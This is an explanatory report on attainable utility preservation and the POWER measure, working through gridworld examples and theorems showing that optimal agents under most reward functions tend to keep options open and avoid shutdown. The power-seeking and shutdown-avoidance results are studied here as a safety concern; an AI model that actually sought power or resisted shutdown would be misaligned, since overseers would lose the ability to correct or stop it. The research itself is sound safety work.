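# Why randomly generated reward functions can proxy for an agent's power

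## Attainable value, power and the question of random rewards

In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that earns an artificial agent as much reward as possible over time. Rewarding the task they want done is usually easy, but listing everything the agent should leave alone is much harder. A robot that earns reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Nobody can list every such object in advance, so researchers have looked for general penalties on disturbing the world.

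In 2018, Alexander Matt Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed one of these penalties, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP penalizes the agent for changing its own ability to earn other rewards, which nobody has asked it to pursue. Other researchers had suggested penalizing changes in the features of the world, or the loss of access to states the agent could otherwise have reached.

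Those other rewards can be random. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave every state of a small grid world a random number between 0 and 1 and penalized the agent for changing how much of that reward it could get. These rewards contain no information about what people want, yet the agents still reached their goals and mostly avoided the damage that the designers had in mind but had not described. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) got a similar effect in far larger worlds with a single auxiliary reward. Explaining why a random goal might prevent such damage, rather than just protect random things, requires exact definitions, first of what an agent could attain and then of power.

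### A robot, a closet and two rooms

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and the action.

As an example, suppose a robot is in a building with four states, one for each room: hall, closet, kitchen and workshop. In the hall it can stay put, enter the closet or enter the kitchen, and either door locks behind it. The closet has no other exit. The kitchen and the workshop connect, so the robot can stay in either for good or walk between them. Its moves always succeed.

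We can now add a reward function that assigns 0 to the hall, 0.5 to the closet, 0.2 to the kitchen and 0.8 to the workshop. At every time step, the robot collects the reward for its current state. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. With γ = 0.9, the next step's reward is multiplied by 0.9, the one after by 0.81, and so on. A reward of r at every step forever then adds up to r/(1 − γ), which here is 10r.

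The attainable value of a state, also called its optimal value or attainable utility, is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could collect from there. In the closet the robot can only collect 0.5 per step forever, so the attainable value is 5. In the workshop it is 8. In the kitchen the robot does best to take 0.2 now and move to the workshop, which gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4; staying in the kitchen would give only 2. From the hall the best plan is to go through the kitchen, which gives 0.9 × 7.4 = 6.66.

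A Q-value is the attainable value if the agent first takes a given action and then acts optimally. From the hall, entering the closet has a Q-value of 4.5 and entering the kitchen has one of 6.66. Standing still for one step has a Q-value of about 5.99, lower than 6.66 only because of the delay.

All of these numbers measure what the robot could do, whether or not it ever does so. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which Turner proposed AUP, likens this distinction to the one between the dollars a person has and the additional dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally.

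### POWER as an average

Attainable value depends on the reward function. The kitchen will rate above the closet for somebody who likes workshops, but not for somebody who likes closets. To connect attainable value to power, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from a view common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If attainable value measures the ability to achieve one goal, then its average over many reward functions measures the ability to achieve goals in general.

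The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, over which the agent has no control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the agent then adds up ever more future steps at nearly full weight. Turner and his co-authors correct both defects and write the result in capitals, to keep it apart from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

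Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V_R(s, γ) is its attainable value at state s, and R(s) is the present reward. Subtracting the present reward leaves future rewards with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future reward per step, which puts agents with different discount rates on the same scale.

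The values are easy to calculate when each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If the closet's reward is r, a robot in the closet collects r at every later step, so the quantity inside the average is exactly r. The average of a uniform draw is 1/2, so a dead end like the closet has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount rate.

A robot starting in the kitchen has two relevant reward draws, one for the kitchen and one for the workshop. From the next step onward, it can stay in whichever room has the higher reward, so its reward per step is the larger of two uniform numbers. The chance that both fall below some x is x², so the larger number averages 2/3. The POWER of the kitchen is therefore 2/3, again at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues describe these two figures as the expected maxima of one and two draws. The maximum is taken for each goal separately, because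 the robot knows its rewards before choosing a room, and the results are then averaged over goals.

They also work out an intermediate case, in which the robot cannot stay in the workshop and has to step back into the kitchen after each visit. It can have the better of the two rewards only on every other step, and must take the kitchen's on the steps between. POWER becomes (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 for a very short-sighted robot towards 7/12 for a very far-sighted one. A place the robot can visit but not stay in therefore adds to its POWER, though less than a place where it can stay.

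In general, the expected maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1), so three lasting options give 3/4 and four give 4/5. Each further option adds less than the one before. How many options count depends on the discount rate. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates this with a small game in which a player can take candy at once, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If the future hardly counts, the player is in effect choosing between the candy state and the waiting state, and averages 2/3. If the future counts almost fully, the player is in effect choosing among the three final states, and the average rises to 3/4. In the robot's building, a far-sighted robot in the hall has a POWER close to 4/5, since it can still end up in any of the four places. Entering the kitchen lowers its POWER to 2/3, and entering the closet lowers it to 1/2.

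These fractions hold for independent uniform rewards only; under a distribution that always favours the closet, the closet would come out on top.

Computing the average attainable value takes a few lines of algebra in a building with four states, but nobody can do it in most worlds. There are infinitely many reward functions, and finding the attainable value of even one may require long training. Using POWER in practice therefore means estimating it from a sample of reward functions, preferably a small one.

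### The AUP penalty

An auxiliary reward is a reward function that the agent has no instruction to pursue and that serves only to measure what the agent could attain. AUP compares two Q-values for it: one for the action under consideration, and one for the no-op, the action of doing nothing. The agent's ordinary reward for the action goes down in proportion to the gap between them. With a single auxiliary reward the rule is

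R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, no-op)|

where R is the reward for the actual task and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. With several auxiliary rewards, Turner and colleagues average the gaps in their 2020 paper. The 2019 version sums them and divides by a scaling term, which changes the units and leaves the idea alone. Doing nothing always costs nothing, since the two Q-values are then the same.

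The vertical bars mean that AUP penalizes gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues illustrate this in the 2019 paper with a housekeeping agent whose task is to vacuum. Toppling the table to get at the dust underneath makes the agent worse at setting the table, while accidentally switching on a stove burner makes it better at making an omelet. AUP penalizes both changes, although neither ability has anything to do with vacuuming.

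To apply the rule to the robot in the hall, suppose its task gives a reward of 1 for leaving by either door, so the task itself favors neither. Let λ be 1, and let the reward function used above (0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8) now be the auxiliary one. Entering the closet changes the auxiliary Q-value from 5.99 to 4.5, a penalty of about 1.49, which leaves the robot worse off than if it had stood still. Entering the kitchen changes it from 5.99 to 6.66, a penalty of about 0.67, which leaves a net gain. The robot therefore enters the kitchen, which keeps two rooms open to it, even though neither reward function was designed to discourage dead ends.

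If the auxiliary reward function instead assigns 0.9 to the closet, 0.2 to the kitchen, 0.4 to the workshop and 0 to the hall, the same calculation yields a penalty of 0.81 for the closet and 3.87 for the kitchen, so the robot locks itself in the closet. Both reward functions are ordinary draws from the same distribution. For AUP with random rewards to work, helpful draws must be more common or more decisive than misleading ones, and the definition of the penalty does not by itself guarantee that.

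### Results first, theory afterwards

AUP predates its use of random rewards. *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines impact as change in the ability to achieve goals, and its general formulation uses the infinite set of all computable utility functions as the goals. The post already describes power informally, as being in a position that makes arbitrary goals easier to achieve. It also includes a theorem that an agent cannot change its ability to pursue its own goal without changing its ability to pursue at least one other. This gives some reason to think the penalty is hard to avoid when the set contains every goal, but not when it contains only a few chosen at random.

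The 2019 gridworld paper replaced the infinite set with a finite random one. *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, the post announcing the work, lists low-impact behaviour under random preferences first among its key results. The paper's three authors call the finding striking and infer that their notion of impact must be general. Their guess is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how a random preference becomes useful.

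In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan asked Turner why preserving the ability to do random things should relate to anything people care about. Turner said that when he wrote the 2019 paper, "I had no idea what the answer to that question was", at least on a formal level. His intuition was that abilities tend to rise and fall together, since an agent that dies can pursue no goal at all, and an agent that becomes faster gets better at many goals at once. He said he wrote the power paper to find out what about the structure of the world makes this so. He began by asking what AUP would do in very small MDPs, and only then noticed that the same mathematics applied to the older AI safety question of whether agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power.

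Turner's earlier account agrees with this one. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a 2020 post on the experiments, he wrote that he knew of no existing theory that explained the results, and that he had spent the previous summer proving theorems for that reason. By the end of 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli had written that they suspected attainable value at a state is heavily correlated across reward functions, which would explain why one auxiliary reward could take the place of many. They did not measure the correlation. The conference version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* followed in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers both the experiments and the theory.

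Turner built the theory partly to account for the gridworld results, so they cannot also count as a successful prediction of the theory.

He has also come to think the theory is less widely applicable. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* saying that the post's narrow technical claims are correct, but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment" because its picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning is unrealistic. This objection seems more serious for forecasting what a trained system will pursue than for AUP, which uses auxiliary rewards as measuring instruments and doesn't assume that the agent wants them. AUP mostly needs the theory for arithmetic about attainable values.

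### Tracking power and protecting what people value

The puzzle about random rewards combines two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that when an action changes the attainable value of a sampled reward, it has probably also changed the agent's POWER by a corresponding amount. This claim concerns only an MDP and a distribution of reward functions, not what people want, and in a small enough world one can check it by hand.

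The other is a protection claim: an agent that preserves its attainable value for sampled rewards will also preserve what people care about. The hope behind AUP is that a correct reward function exists, although the designers cannot write it down, and that an agent which stays able to pursue many goals will stay able to pursue that one. The designers can then notice that the present reward is wrong and replace it. Much of the benefit depends on this replacement, because the agent's preserved ability goes unused if it never receives a better goal.

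Filan also pointed out that when a robot breaks a vase, the loss that matters is the owner's, but AUP measures the robot's. Turner answered that the robot's abilities are much easier to specify, since its designers know what actions it has, while nobody knows how to list everything a person can do. He thought the substitution gives a lower bound on how far things can go wrong, provided that people can still correct the robot and that the robot's attainable value for the right goal is a fair measure of theirs. He added that it isn't always a fair measure, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner, which would be little evidence of how the owner is doing.

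Either claim can hold where the other fails. Suppose the robot in the hall breaks a vase that has no bearing on where it can go, in a model whose states record only the robot's location. The robot's POWER and the attainable value of every sampled reward stay the same, so the sample tracks POWER perfectly even though the vase is broken. An auxiliary reward given only for an intact vase would protect the vase very well but would be a poor guide to the robot's POWER.

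## Why one sampled reward can tell which situation gives more power

In their 2019 gridworld paper, Turner and colleagues asked whether attainable values correlate across a wide range of reward functions. For one reward function to stand in for the average, as it does in their later experiments, its attainable value must usually be higher in situations where POWER is higher. One reason to expect this is that the reward function determines which future is best for the agent but doesn't change which futures the agent can reach.

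### One list of plans for every reward function

A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action in each state. A policy's visit distribution from a given starting state adds up the agent's visits to each state, counting a visit after t steps as γ^t.

The robot starts in the kitchen, with γ = 0.9. If it stays there forever, it makes 10 discounted visits to the kitchen. If it walks to the workshop and stays, it makes 1 visit to the kitchen and 9 to the workshop. If it alternates between the two rooms, it makes about 5.26 visits to the kitchen and 4.74 to the workshop. The discounted visits always add up to 10 because the robot has to be somewhere at every step.

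To value a policy, multiply the visits to each state by that state's reward and add up the results. Attainable value is the largest total on the list:

V_R(s, γ) = max over f in F(s) of [sum over states x of f(x) × R(x)]

Here F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from s. With a reward of 0.2 for the kitchen and 0.8 for the workshop, the three policies are worth 2, 7.4 and 4.84, so the attainable value is 7.4, as before.

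The set F(s) depends on the building and the discount rate, and the reward function only supplies weights afterwards. Even two unrelated reward functions can share this set, so locking a door removes the same plans for both.

Some plans on the list don't affect the highest value the agent can get. The visits from walking back and forth are a weighted average of the visits from the other two plans, about 47% staying in the kitchen and 53% moving to the workshop, so the plan's value always lies between theirs. Turner and colleagues call a plan like this dominated, since no reward function makes it the single best choice, and they ignore it in their theorems.

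### When one situation includes everything the other offers

The comparison is easiest when every plan available in situation B is also available in situation A. The best plan in B can then also be chosen in A, so every reward function has at least as much attainable value at A as at B, whatever distribution it is drawn from.

Suppose somebody bolts the workshop door while the robot is in the kitchen, and rewards depend only on which room the robot is in. The robot can now only stay in the kitchen. If the kitchen has the higher reward, the robot loses nothing. If the workshop has the higher reward, attainable value falls by 9 times the difference between the two rewards. With independent uniform rewards, each case has a probability of 1/2 and the average loss across both cases is 1.5, which corresponds to a fall in POWER from 2/3 to 1/2. A single sampled reward function therefore has a 1/2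 chance of showing a loss from the bolt and can never show a gain.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a similar result for agents that move through a finite decision tree towards final outcomes. Each agent has a random utility function over those outcomes. Tarsney assumes that the distribution of utility functions is symmetric, meaning that any reshuffling of utilities among outcomes is equally likely. He also assumes that every range of utilities is possible and that the outcomes are almost never all equally good. If one position offers every lottery over outcomes that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. The agent isn't certain to do so, because its favourite lottery may be available in both.

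Tarsney shows that a random agent prefers the larger set of lotteries with probability 1 if it meets the stronger condition of extending beyond the smaller set in every direction. An agent might gain this kind of advantage from more money, energy or computing power, to the extent that these raise its chances of achieving any goal, though Tarsney grants that this involves some idealization. A single random goal would then be enough to identify the more powerful position.

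Shutdown is the extreme case, because a robot that has shut down for good has only one plan left. Tarsney similarly describes death as a position with a single lottery, and adds that a surviving agent could more or less obtain that lottery by doing nothing. In an MDP, a running robot that can switch itself off can get the off state's rewards one step later. So if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the running robot's attainable value is at least γ times that of the switched-off robot. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the attainable value is 10 for the robot that is already off and 9 for the running robot. This difference of 1, the maximum reward for one step, is the largest advantage the off state can have.

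The same reasoning applies in both directions when the agent can undo a move. The robot can go from the kitchen to the workshop or back in one step, so under any reward function the values of the two rooms differ by at most one step's reward. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards, which is 0.1 here. Easily reversible steps therefore have little effect on how much reward the agent can get under any sampled reward function, whereas an irreversible loss can have a large effect.

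Real choices are seldom this convenient. As Tarsney says, most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open. When the robot in the hall enters the kitchen, it gives up the closet, which is a serious loss under some reward functions.

### When the options match only after relabelling

The closet and the kitchen have no plans in common. But if the two rooms swapped names, the closet's only plan, staying put for good, would also be one of the kitchen's plans. Turner and colleagues say that one set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if relabelling the states in this way carries every member of the second set into the first. The relabelling can only swap pairs of states and must leave the others alone.

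Turner and colleagues show in Proposition 6.6 that if A's visit distributions contain a copy of B's undominated ones, then A has at least as much POWER as B for most distributions of rewards, at every discount rate. To define "most", take any bounded distribution of rewards and form its orbit, the collection of distributions obtained by reassigning the rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many members of the orbit must give A strictly more POWER as give B strictly more. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that A cannot lose. The proposition also covers single reward functions, since a distribution may put all its probability on one.

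The proof works by matching. Recall the misleading reward function that sent the robot into the closet, with 0.9 for the closet, 0.2 for the kitchen, 0.4 for the workshop and 0 for the hall. Call it R. Its attainable value is 9 in the closet and 3.8 in the kitchen. Let R′ be the same function after the closet and the kitchen exchange rewards. Then

V_R′(kitchen) ≥ V_R(closet) > V_R(kitchen) ≥ V_R′(closet)

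or in numbers, 9 ≥ 9 > 3.8 ≥ 2. The leftmost inequality holds because the robot can do in the kitchen whatever it could do in the closet, and the kitchen now pays what the closet used to pay. The rightmost one holds because the closet now pays what the kitchen used to pay, and staying in the kitchen was already one of the robot's plans. So whenever a reward function makes the closet worth more, its partner makes the kitchen worth more. Undoing the swap recovers the original, so no two misleading functions have the same partner. They therefore cannot outnumber the helpful ones.

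The orbit of R has 24 members, one for each way of assigning four different numbers to four rooms. At γ = 0.9, the kitchen has the higher attainable value under 16 of them and the closet under 8. At γ = 0.1 they split 12 to 12, because a robot this short-sighted mostly compares the closet's reward with the kitchen's own, and the workshop hardly counts. (POWER leaves out the reward of the present room, and it splits the orbit 16 to 8 at both discount rates.)

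The vote counts every reassignment of rewards equally, but Turner and colleagues caution that some may be more likely than others in practice. If a designer draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, every reassignment is equally likely, so this caution doesn't apply. When a majority of the reassignments in each orbit favor one situation, a single sampled reward function is then more likely than not to favor it too. With independent uniform rewards, the kitchen has a higher attainable value than the closet with probability 1/2 + γ/6, which is 65% at γ = 0.9 and 52% at γ = 0.1.

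Tarsney likewise finds, for decision trees, that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position whose set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of the other's. He also shows that this cannot always be strengthened to "more likely", even when the larger set has extra lotteries. An extra lottery might, for instance, be a blend of the two lotteries the agent is comparing. Its value then always falls between theirs, so it never changes which position the agent chooses.

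So far, the guarantee is only that one draw does no worse than a coin flip. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens it by counting the copies of B's options in A. Suppose that n different swaps each carry B's options into A, and that each swap leaves the other copies unchanged. Then every reward function that makes B worth more has n partners that make A worth more, and no two such functions share a partner. So A is worth at least as much as B under at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in every orbit.

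They illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and in four of them the best ending requires staying alive. In a small MDP with four states where the agent can remain, one of them shutdown, a far-sighted agent does best to avoid shutdown under at least three quarters of the reward functions in every orbit. The earlier bound was one half. For Pac-Man itself, which has a great many possible endings, they suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

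For the kitchen, the number of copies of the closet's plan depends on how far ahead the robot looks. At an ordinary discount rate there is only one, because any plan that ends in the workshop must begin with a visit to the kitchen. As γ approaches 1, that visit stops mattering because only the long run counts. Staying in the kitchen and staying in the workshop are then both copies of staying in the closet, so the guaranteed share rises to two thirds. Turner and colleagues note that the symmetries Proposition 6.6 requires are hard to satisfy, since entire visit distributions have to match, including the route. They therefore prove a second version for γ = 1, which compares only the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run.

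An option also has to be within the agent's abilities. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to fetch a key to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli infer from published scores that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets the key, so rewards for items elsewhere in the game could not change its behaviour. By the same reasoning, an auxiliary Q-value learned by such an algorithm would not change if all the other rooms became unreachable.

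Counting whole copies is imprecise when one situation has two options and another has three, because the larger set contains more than one copy of the smaller but fewer than two. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that reward functions then favour the larger set by at least three to two, but they don't prove the general claim. A direct count is enough to show this when rewards are independent and the options are places to stay.

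### Counting the places where an agent can stay

The calculations below and the figures for the robot's building above are original to this report. A reader can check them using only the distribution of the largest of several uniform draws.

Suppose that from situation A the agent can reach n states where it can stay forever, and from situation B it can reach m such states, with n > m and no state in both sets. Rewards are independent and uniform. As γ approaches 1, the few steps needed to reach the best state stop mattering, so the attainable value per step approaches the highest reward in each situation's set. POWER therefore approaches n/(n + 1) for A and m/(m + 1) for B.

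A single sampled reward function gives each of these m + n states a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any state. It falls in A's set with probability n/(m + n), and whenever it does, A has the higher attainable value. This probability is the same for any continuous distribution.

If one situation offers one lasting state and the other offers three, their POWER is 0.50 and 0.75, and a single sampled reward function ranks them correctly 75% of the time. If they offer nine and ten, their POWER is 0.900 and 0.909, and a single sample ranks them correctly 10 times in 19, or about 53% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

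In this model, a draw favors A, the situation that gives more power, more often than it favors B, and by a larger margin on average. When the draw favors A, A's lead in reward per step averages (m + n)/((m + n + 1)(m + 1)). When it favors B, B's lead averages (m + n)/((m + n + 1)(n + 1)), which is smaller because n is larger than m.

| Lasting states (B against A) | POWER of B and A | Chance that one draw is right | Average lead when right | Average lead when wrong |
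|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.500 and 0.667 | 67% | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 1 against 3 | 0.500 and 0.750 | 75% | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1 against 10 | 0.500 and 0.909 | 91% | 0.458 | 0.083 |
| 9 against 10 | 0.900 and 0.909 | 53% | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| 10 against 20 | 0.909 and 0.952 | 67% | 0.088 | 0.046 |

The chance of a correct ranking depends on the ratio of the two sets' sizes. One draw distinguishes 10 places from 20 as reliably as it distinguishes 1 from 2, even though the difference in POWER is about a quarter as large. So anyone who takes "large differences in power" to mean only large differences in POWER will underestimate how reliable one draw is when both situations already offer many options.

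In many practical cases an action removes options without adding any, and then a sampled reward never shows a gain in power. If the agent starts with N lasting states and loses k of them, the sampled reward shows a loss exactly when its best state is among those k, which has probability k/N. A far-sighted robot that goes from the hall into the closet gives up three places out of four, so three draws in four show a loss. The remaining quarter are ties, whereas they would be mistakes if one place were compared with three separate ones. If an action destroys only one option in a hundred, 99 draws in 100 show no change.

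One draw is also less reliable for ranking several situations at once. Turner and colleagues point out that their majority results compare two situations at a time, and that the reward functions that make up one majority may not be the same as those that make up another. Take three situations with one, two and three lasting states, all separate. A single draw ranks each pair correctly with a probability between 60% and 75%, but it gets the complete order right only one time in three, compared with one in six for random guessing.

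These counts are only as meaningful as the model's division of the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a designer could reverse the count by replacing a single shutdown state with a large network of equally harmless states, without changing anything of substance.

### How widely attainable values scatter

A person who has only one sample may want to use it as an estimate of POWER itself, and not just to rank two situations. How good the estimate is depends on how far attainable value varies from one reward function to the next. With n lasting states and γ near 1, attainable value per step averages n/(n + 1). It falls below x with probability xⁿ, so its square averages n/(n + 2). Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance:

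n/(n + 2) − n²/(n + 1)² = n/((n + 1)²(n + 2))

For one lasting state, the standard deviation, which is the square root of this, is 0.29 around an average of 0.50, so in a dead end a single draw is very weak evidence about POWER. For three states it is 0.19 around 0.75, for ten 0.08 around 0.91, and for a hundred 0.01 around 0.99. As options multiply, almost every reward function gives at least one of them a high reward, so attainable values cluster around their average.

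Despite this clustering, each additional option is harder to detect with one sampled reward than the last. Going from n options to n + 1 raises POWER by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which shrinks roughly as 1/n², while the standard deviation shrinks only as 1/n. Averaging over several rewards reduces the scatter.

The same figures can be used to answer the 2019 question about correlation within this model. If one of two situations is picked at random and its attainable value is measured under two unrelated reward functions, the correlation between the two measurements depends on how many lasting states each situation has. It is 0.48 for situations with one and ten lasting states, 0.21 for one and three, and 0.003 for nine and ten. Turner and colleagues' later suspicion of a strong correlation is therefore plausible when the situations differ greatly in what the agent can still do, but wrong when they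 are nearly alike.

The correlation between one lasting state and ten rises from 0.48 to 0.98 when a dead end such as "game over" has a fixed reward of 0, the minimum, instead of a random reward like every other state. The agent then loses a large amount of reward by being destroyed under almost every sampled reward function.

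## What a change in a sampled reward's value measures

So far the sampled reward has served only to rank two situations by power. AUP also uses the size of the change. The more an action changes the attainable value of a sampled reward, the larger the agent's penalty. That size is related to the change in POWER but usually doesn't equal it. The difference depends on which options the action removes and adds, on the discount rate, and on what the designers compare the action with.

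### The full penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, a version of the gridworld paper, use a finite set of auxiliary rewards, each with its own Q-values Q_i. They define three quantities:

PENALTY(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

SCALE(s) = sum over i of Q_i(s, no-op)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE is the total auxiliary value the agent could still attain if it did nothing for one step, so the penalty becomes a fraction of that total. For the robot in the hall, the auxiliary Q-value for standing still was 5.99. Entering the closet changed the Q-value by 1.49, or 25%, and entering the kitchen changed it by 0.67, or 11%.

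Without the division, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would make the penalty ten times as heavy, although nothing in the world had changed. The division cancels such a factor, but not a constant added to every reward. Adding 1 to the reward of every room doesn't change the gap of 1.49, but it raises the Q-value for standing still to 15.99, so the penalty for the closet falls to only 9%. Rewards drawn from 1 to 2 therefore restrain an agent less than rewards drawn from 0 to 1. Turner and colleagues also let the designer use the penalty of some mild action as SCALE, and they show that neither change to the auxiliary rewards then has any effect.

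The scaling gives λ a fixed meaning when reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, as in most of their levels. The agent can then attain nothing for any auxiliary reward, so the fraction is exactly 1 and the agent nets 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task, whichever rewards the designer drew. The 2020 formula has no scaling term, so a suitable λ depends on how large the learned Q-values are.

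### A lower limit on the average penalty

Turner has noted in a footnote that the unscaled penalty, averaged over the whole distribution of reward functions, is at least as large as the expected change in the agent's power.

For each reward function, subtract the Q-value of the no-op from the Q-value of the action. Let G be the average gain, counting every loss as zero, and let L be the average loss, counting every gain as zero. The average attainable value then changes by G − L, because gains and losses cancel. The average penalty is G + L, because the absolute value turns losses into positive numbers before anyone averages them. Neither G nor L can be negative, so

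G + L ≥ |G − L|

The two sides differ by twice the smaller of G and L. They are equal only if the action helps no reward function or hurts none.

This can be expressed in terms of POWER if rewards depend only on the state and have the same average in every state, as independent uniform rewards do. The average Q-values of the action and the no-op then differ by γ²/(1 − γ) times the difference in POWER between the states they lead to, and the average penalty is at least as large as this gap in Q-value. For a far-sighted agent, multiplying by 1 − γ shows that the average penalty per step is at least the difference in POWER.

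An action that greatly changes the agent's power must therefore have a large average penalty, though other actions can have one without changing the agent's power at all.

### How much the penalty can exceed the change in power

The model of lasting states, with γ near 1 and independent uniform rewards, shows how loose the limit can be. Suppose the agent could stay in any of n states if it did nothing, and in any of m entirely different states if it acts. The average gap between the best reward in one set and the best in the other is

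2(m + n)/(m + n + 1) − m/(m + 1) − n/(n + 1)

This is twice the expected maximum of all the draws together, minus the expected maximum of each set. The table also includes actions that leave some of the original options in place.

| What the action does | Change in POWER | Average penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps 1 option for 1 other | 0 | 0.333 |
| Swaps 3 options for 1 other | 0.250 | 0.350 |
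| Swaps 10 options for 10 others | 0 | 0.087 |
| Swaps 10 options for 1 other | 0.409 | 0.424 |
| Keeps 1 of 3 options | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Destroys 1 of 10 options | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Replaces 1 of 10 options with a new one | 0 | 0.015 |

When the options are nested, meaning that the action only removes some or only adds some, the penalty equals the change in POWER. When the two sets of options don't overlap, the penalty exceeds the change in POWER by less than 1/(n + 1), where n is the size of the larger set. This difference is small when n is large, but changes in POWER also shrink as options multiply, so a large n doesn't make the penalty proportional to the change in POWER. Proportionality requires that the options be nested or that one set be much larger than the other.

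The penalty ranks some changes oddly. It is larger for exchanging one dead end for another than for giving up two of three options, although only giving up options reduces the agent's power. It is also larger for replacing one of ten options than for destroying that option without replacing it, because the penalty includes both the gain and the loss.

Drawing more auxiliary rewards doesn't help with this, because the penalty converges to the average absolute change as the sample grows. With a thousand rewards, an agent that swaps one dead end for another receives a penalty of about 0.333. To estimate the change in power, the designer would have to average the signed differences before taking the absolute value. Turner confirmed on AXRP that the 2019 paper takes the absolute values first and then averages them. With a single auxiliary reward, the two methods give the same result.

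AUP's penalty takes the absolute value of each change before averaging, which is partly why it measures power poorly but also makes it better at protecting particular things. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) considers a penalty on reductions in empowerment, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states. If an agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase that the belt then destroys, it loses some reachable states and gains others, so its empowerment may stay the same and the penalty would miss the broken vase. A penalty on the net change in POWER has the same weakness, since a loss isn't penalized if the agent gains equally good options elsewhere. Taking absolute values first prevents gains from canceling losses.

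### Reversible moves and the discount rate

An agent has to move around to do anything useful, and moving also changes the attainable value of random rewards. Turner and colleagues limit how much in their 2020 paper. Suppose the agent can get from state s to state t with certainty in k steps, and back again in k steps. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then no reward function gives the two states attainable values further apart than

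(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

The earlier argument for the kitchen and the workshop also applies here, with k steps instead of one. At worst, an agent in s collects no reward on its way to t and then receives γ^k times the attainable value of t. It therefore loses at most a fraction 1 − γ^k of t's attainable value, which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

A move that takes four steps to undo can lower the value by at most 1.6% of the highest possible value at γ = 0.996, the default in the 2019 gridworlds, and by at most 11.5% at γ = 0.97, the rate in the 2020 SafeLife experiments. Both limits equal about four steps' worth of reward (3.98 and 3.82). But a permanent loss can lower the value by up to 250 at γ = 0.996 and only up to 33 at γ = 0.97, so a lower γ makes it harder to tell permanent damage from a move that can be undone.

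A robot in the kitchen can walk to the workshop, which it can undo in one step, or bolt the workshop door permanently and stay in the kitchen. The table gives the average penalty for each action as a share of what the robot could attain on average if it did nothing. Rewards depend only on the room and are drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

| Discount rate | Walking to the workshop | Bolting the door for good |
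|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 21% |
| 0.97 | 1.5% | 24% |
| 0.996 | 0.2% | 25% |

If γ is below 2/3, the robot is penalized more for walking next door than for locking itself in. When γ is this low, the rewards of the nearest rooms make up most of the attainable value, and every step changes which rooms are nearest. Discounting also caused the 11% penalty for entering the kitchen from the hall. The auxiliary reward's best plan went through the kitchen anyway, so entering it only put the robot one step further along that plan. That step raises the value by a factor of 1/0.9 at γ = 0.9, but by only 0.4% at γ = 0.996.

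Turner and colleagues saw this effect in the gridworlds, where low discount rates substantially penalised movement. In a level where the agent has to get past a crate without wedging it in a corner, the best rate was about 0.996. Performance fell as γ came still closer to 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-values. A designer therefore can't just choose the highest rate available, even though higher rates penalise movement less.

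### Gains and losses

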